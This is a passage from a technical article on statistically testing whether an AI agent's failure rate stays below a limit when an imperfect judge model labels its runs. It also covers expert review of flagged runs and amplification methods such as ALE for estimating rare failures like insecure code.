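An agent exactly at the limit has a label rate of f + Jα. When J is positive, θ is below α exactly when p is below this value, so the company can test the label rate instead. It estimates s and f from m₁ checked failures and m₀ checked non-failures, then sets q = f̂ + Ĵα. At the 5% significance level, the agent passes if its observed label rate is below

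c = q − 1.645 √[q(1 − q)/n + α²ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀].

The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the n labels. The other two widen the safety margin to allow for uncertainty in s and f.

For the company's original agent and α = 5%, q is 6.85%. If s and f were known exactly, the threshold would be 5.9%. Estimating them from 100 checked failures and 400 checked non-failures lowers it to 5.2%. The observed label rate was 5.0%, so the agent narrowly passes. With a limit of 4%, the threshold would be about 4.5% and the agent would fail.

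Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit is at most 5% plus a remainder, which shrinks as the numbers of labels, checked failures and checked non-failures grow. The proof assumes independent runs, a judge with the same s and f in both datasets, and samples large enough for a normal approximation. They call this finite-sample control, but the theorem does not quantify the remainder, so it does not guarantee a chance of at most 5% for any particular sample size. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

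The approximation fails most visibly when the calibration set contains no judge errors. Then ŝ(1 − ŝ) and f̂(1 − f̂) are both zero, so the formula adds no margin for calibration. If a script caught ten of ten known failures, raised no false alarms and flagged none of 3,000 runs, this test would support a limit of 0.1%, although the exact calculation above allows θ to be as high as 0.18%.

#### An unlucky calibration set

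The 5% risk is an average over calibration sets, and a single unlucky set can mislead. Feng and colleagues give an example with 25 checked cases and a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, tested against a limit of 30%. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct answers, so f̂, the estimated rate of false flags, was 53%, which raised the limit on the label rate to 67%. The classifier passed because its observed label rate was only 45%.

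An overestimate of f makes the test easier to pass, because the company then expects more false alarms than occur. Errors mistaken for false alarms, like those in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, are dangerous here because they inflate the estimate of f. Reusing a calibration set also repeats its sampling error in every test. If the company's archive happened to contain 20 false alarms instead of the expected 12, an agent that really fails 1% of the time would pass a test against a 1% limit every month, given enough labels.

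### When the judge helps

Feng and colleagues tried the test on three datasets. Two were Jigsaw, which contains online comments, and a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. Two small language models classified the text in these datasets, and a failure was a wrong classification. In the third dataset, SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe response by Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot. Four judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled the outputs, and the researchers repeated each setting 1,000 times with limits from 1% to 99%.

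The tests generally kept the rate of wrong passes at 5%. With a good judge, the test passed acceptable models considerably more often than a test that used only the human labels. Its advantage was also larger when the model under test was worse. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, especially with poor judges. These experiments are good evidence for the method when failures are common, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. One of the hate-speech classifiers, for example, was wrong 41% of the time.

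The test loses power, but it shows how s and f affect the decision, which helps the evaluator choose a judge. As with PPI, the evaluator has to make that choice on separate data.

They also derive when the judge is worth using at all. If the calibration set is a random sample and judge labels are unlimited, the test beats the human labels alone only if

J² > [α²s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

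For the company's agent and a 5% limit, the left side is 0.59 and the right side is 1.67, so the experts' verdicts alone would give a better test. A judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 1.2% to help, and a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a rate below 0.1%.

The condition is much harder to meet when failures are rarer, because θ is in the denominator. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time and is tested against a 1% limit, even a judge with no false alarms would have to catch more than 99% of failures. A random calibration set would contain so few failures that the company could hardly measure s. Using an archive with many failures avoids that difficulty, but f remains a problem.

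#### How many non-failures to check

Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent is perfect. Its label rate is 3%, while an agent at the limit has a label rate of 3.77%, so the decision depends on a difference of 0.77 percentage points. If the company knew s and f exactly, about 6,000 labelled runs would give the perfect agent a 95% chance of passing.

Because the company has to estimate f, the safety margin is still about 1.645 × √(0.0285/m₀) even with unlimited labels. The perfect agent will pass at least half the time only if this margin is at most 0.77 percentage points, which requires about 1,300 checked non-failures. An 80% chance of passing requires about 3,000. With the 400 in the archive, the perfect agent would pass only about one time in six, mostly when the archive happened to contain 16 or more false alarms instead of the expected 12.

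Feng and colleagues show that restricting s and f to a plausible range recovers some of the lost power, particularly with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates are outside the range, the risk of a wrong pass can exceed 5%.

Checking runs directly would require far fewer checks. If experts read 300 random transcripts and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a perfect agent always passes, provided the experts make no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 transcripts, while the test on labels would need about 130,000 checked non-failures to pass a perfect agent half the time.

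### Checking every flagged run

The usual remedy is to have experts read every flagged run, which removes the false positives and leaves only the sensitivity in question.

In the archive, the judge model caught 80 of 100 failures, so s is at least 71% with 97.5% confidence. If the judge labels 521 new runs and the experts confirm no failures among those it flags, the upper bound on θ is (3.69/521)/0.71, or 1%. The judge would flag about 16 of these runs if the agent were perfect, so the experts would read about 16 transcripts instead of 300. For a limit of 0.1%, the company would need about 5,200 runs, and the experts would read about 156 transcripts.

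This saving makes the judge model useful again for rare failures, even though most of its flags are wrong. Experts may not need to read every flag with equal care. The judge in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* made 51 positive verdicts, of which 19 were false. Eighteen of the 51 cited only symptoms, and 15 of those 18 were false.

The weak point is still s, which comes from archived failures. Reading some unflagged runs can expose a serious problem. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automatic detectors to find users mistreating chatbots, and an audit confirmed only 16.4% of one detector's flags. A small probe found mistreatment in 4 of 29 unflagged items. The probe was not a simple random sample, but it is enough to show that the confirmed flags missed a good deal of mistreatment.

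A probe that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. If experts read 400 random unflagged runs and find no failures, up to 0.75% of unflagged runs could still be failures, so this doesn't help show that θ is below 0.1%.

### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make failures more frequent, measure the higher rate, and use it to calculate the original one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) changes the questions, learning which versions of templated arithmetic problems a model tends to get wrong and sampling more of those. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* changes the model instead, creating unsafe versions of it and reweighting their outputs. It reports matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix a model with a less safe variant and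 extrapolate from the mixtures.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE), from October 2026, builds on these ideas. It applies when developers have trained a model to avoid a failure and still have the earlier version. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Let M be the earlier model and N the safer one. ALE samples from a family of models defined by

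log p_t(u) = log p_M(u) + t[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where u is a possible next token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting t = −1 gives N and t = 0 gives M. Positive values push the model further in the direction opposite to the safety training, which should make the failure more common.

The method then chooses a value of t at which to label outputs. As t rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to increase in a straight line until the failure rate nears 100% and levels off. ALE finds the upper end of the straight part without any labels, by measuring how much the outputs differ from those of M.

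At that value, t*, it labels about 1,000 runs. The share that fail gives the failure rate P*. The slope b of the log failure rate is the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast the log-probability of each output rises with t. The model's own token probabilities supply this number, so a single batch is enough. The estimate at any other t is

P(t) = P* · exp[b(t − t*)].

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on short coding tasks given to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. In their main example, the model should compare two secret tokens with a function that does not leak timing information, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. At t = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

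These results are impressive for rates that are otherwise nearly impossible to measure, but the method has been tested on one model, with fixed prompts and short code. It needs the token probabilities of both versions, which outside auditors of a closed model rarely have. It also gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified runs fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing the direct count for a task on which ALE's estimates would have been too high by factors of about 11 and 71.

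#### What ALE assumes about labels

ALE assumes a "fixed deterministic judge", which always gives the same output the same label, and estimates how often that judge would flag the model's outputs. Failures that the judge misses therefore lower the estimate. If the judge catches 80% of failures at every t, the estimate will be 80% of the true rate.

False alarms can distort ALE's estimate far less than they distort direct counting. Suppose 12% of the amplified runs and 0.001% of the original model's runs are real failures, and on both sets a judge catches 80% of failures and flags 1% of non-failures. Direct counting would give a label rate of 1%, a thousand times too high. By the formula above, ALE would give about 0.002%, only twice the true rate, because most of the flagged runs in the amplified batch are real failures. Experts could also read all of the roughly 107 flagged runs and remove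 the false alarms. This calculation assumes that s and f do not change with t, which the paper did not test.

The direct counts used to validate ALE have no such protection. One benchmark task asks for a function that reads a data file without loading malicious objects from it. After safety training, the test script flagged 5 of 50,000 runs of one version of the model and 8 of 100,000 runs of a later version. Reichherzer and colleagues report that all 13 flagged programs used the safe loading function but did not handle the error it raises on a malicious file, so these test failures are not evidence that the programs would load anything dangerous.

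If failure means unsafe loading, both counts consist entirely of false alarms, and the comparison with ALE changes. The training had targeted the choice of loading function, so amplification probably produced mostly programs with the unsafe one. For the first version, ALE's estimate was close to the direct count, at 0.86 times its value, but it implies about four unsafe programs in 50,000 runs, and there were none. For the later version, the estimate was only 0.12 times the direct count, one of ALE's worst results, but it implies about one unsafe program in 100,000 runs, which is quite consistent with finding none.
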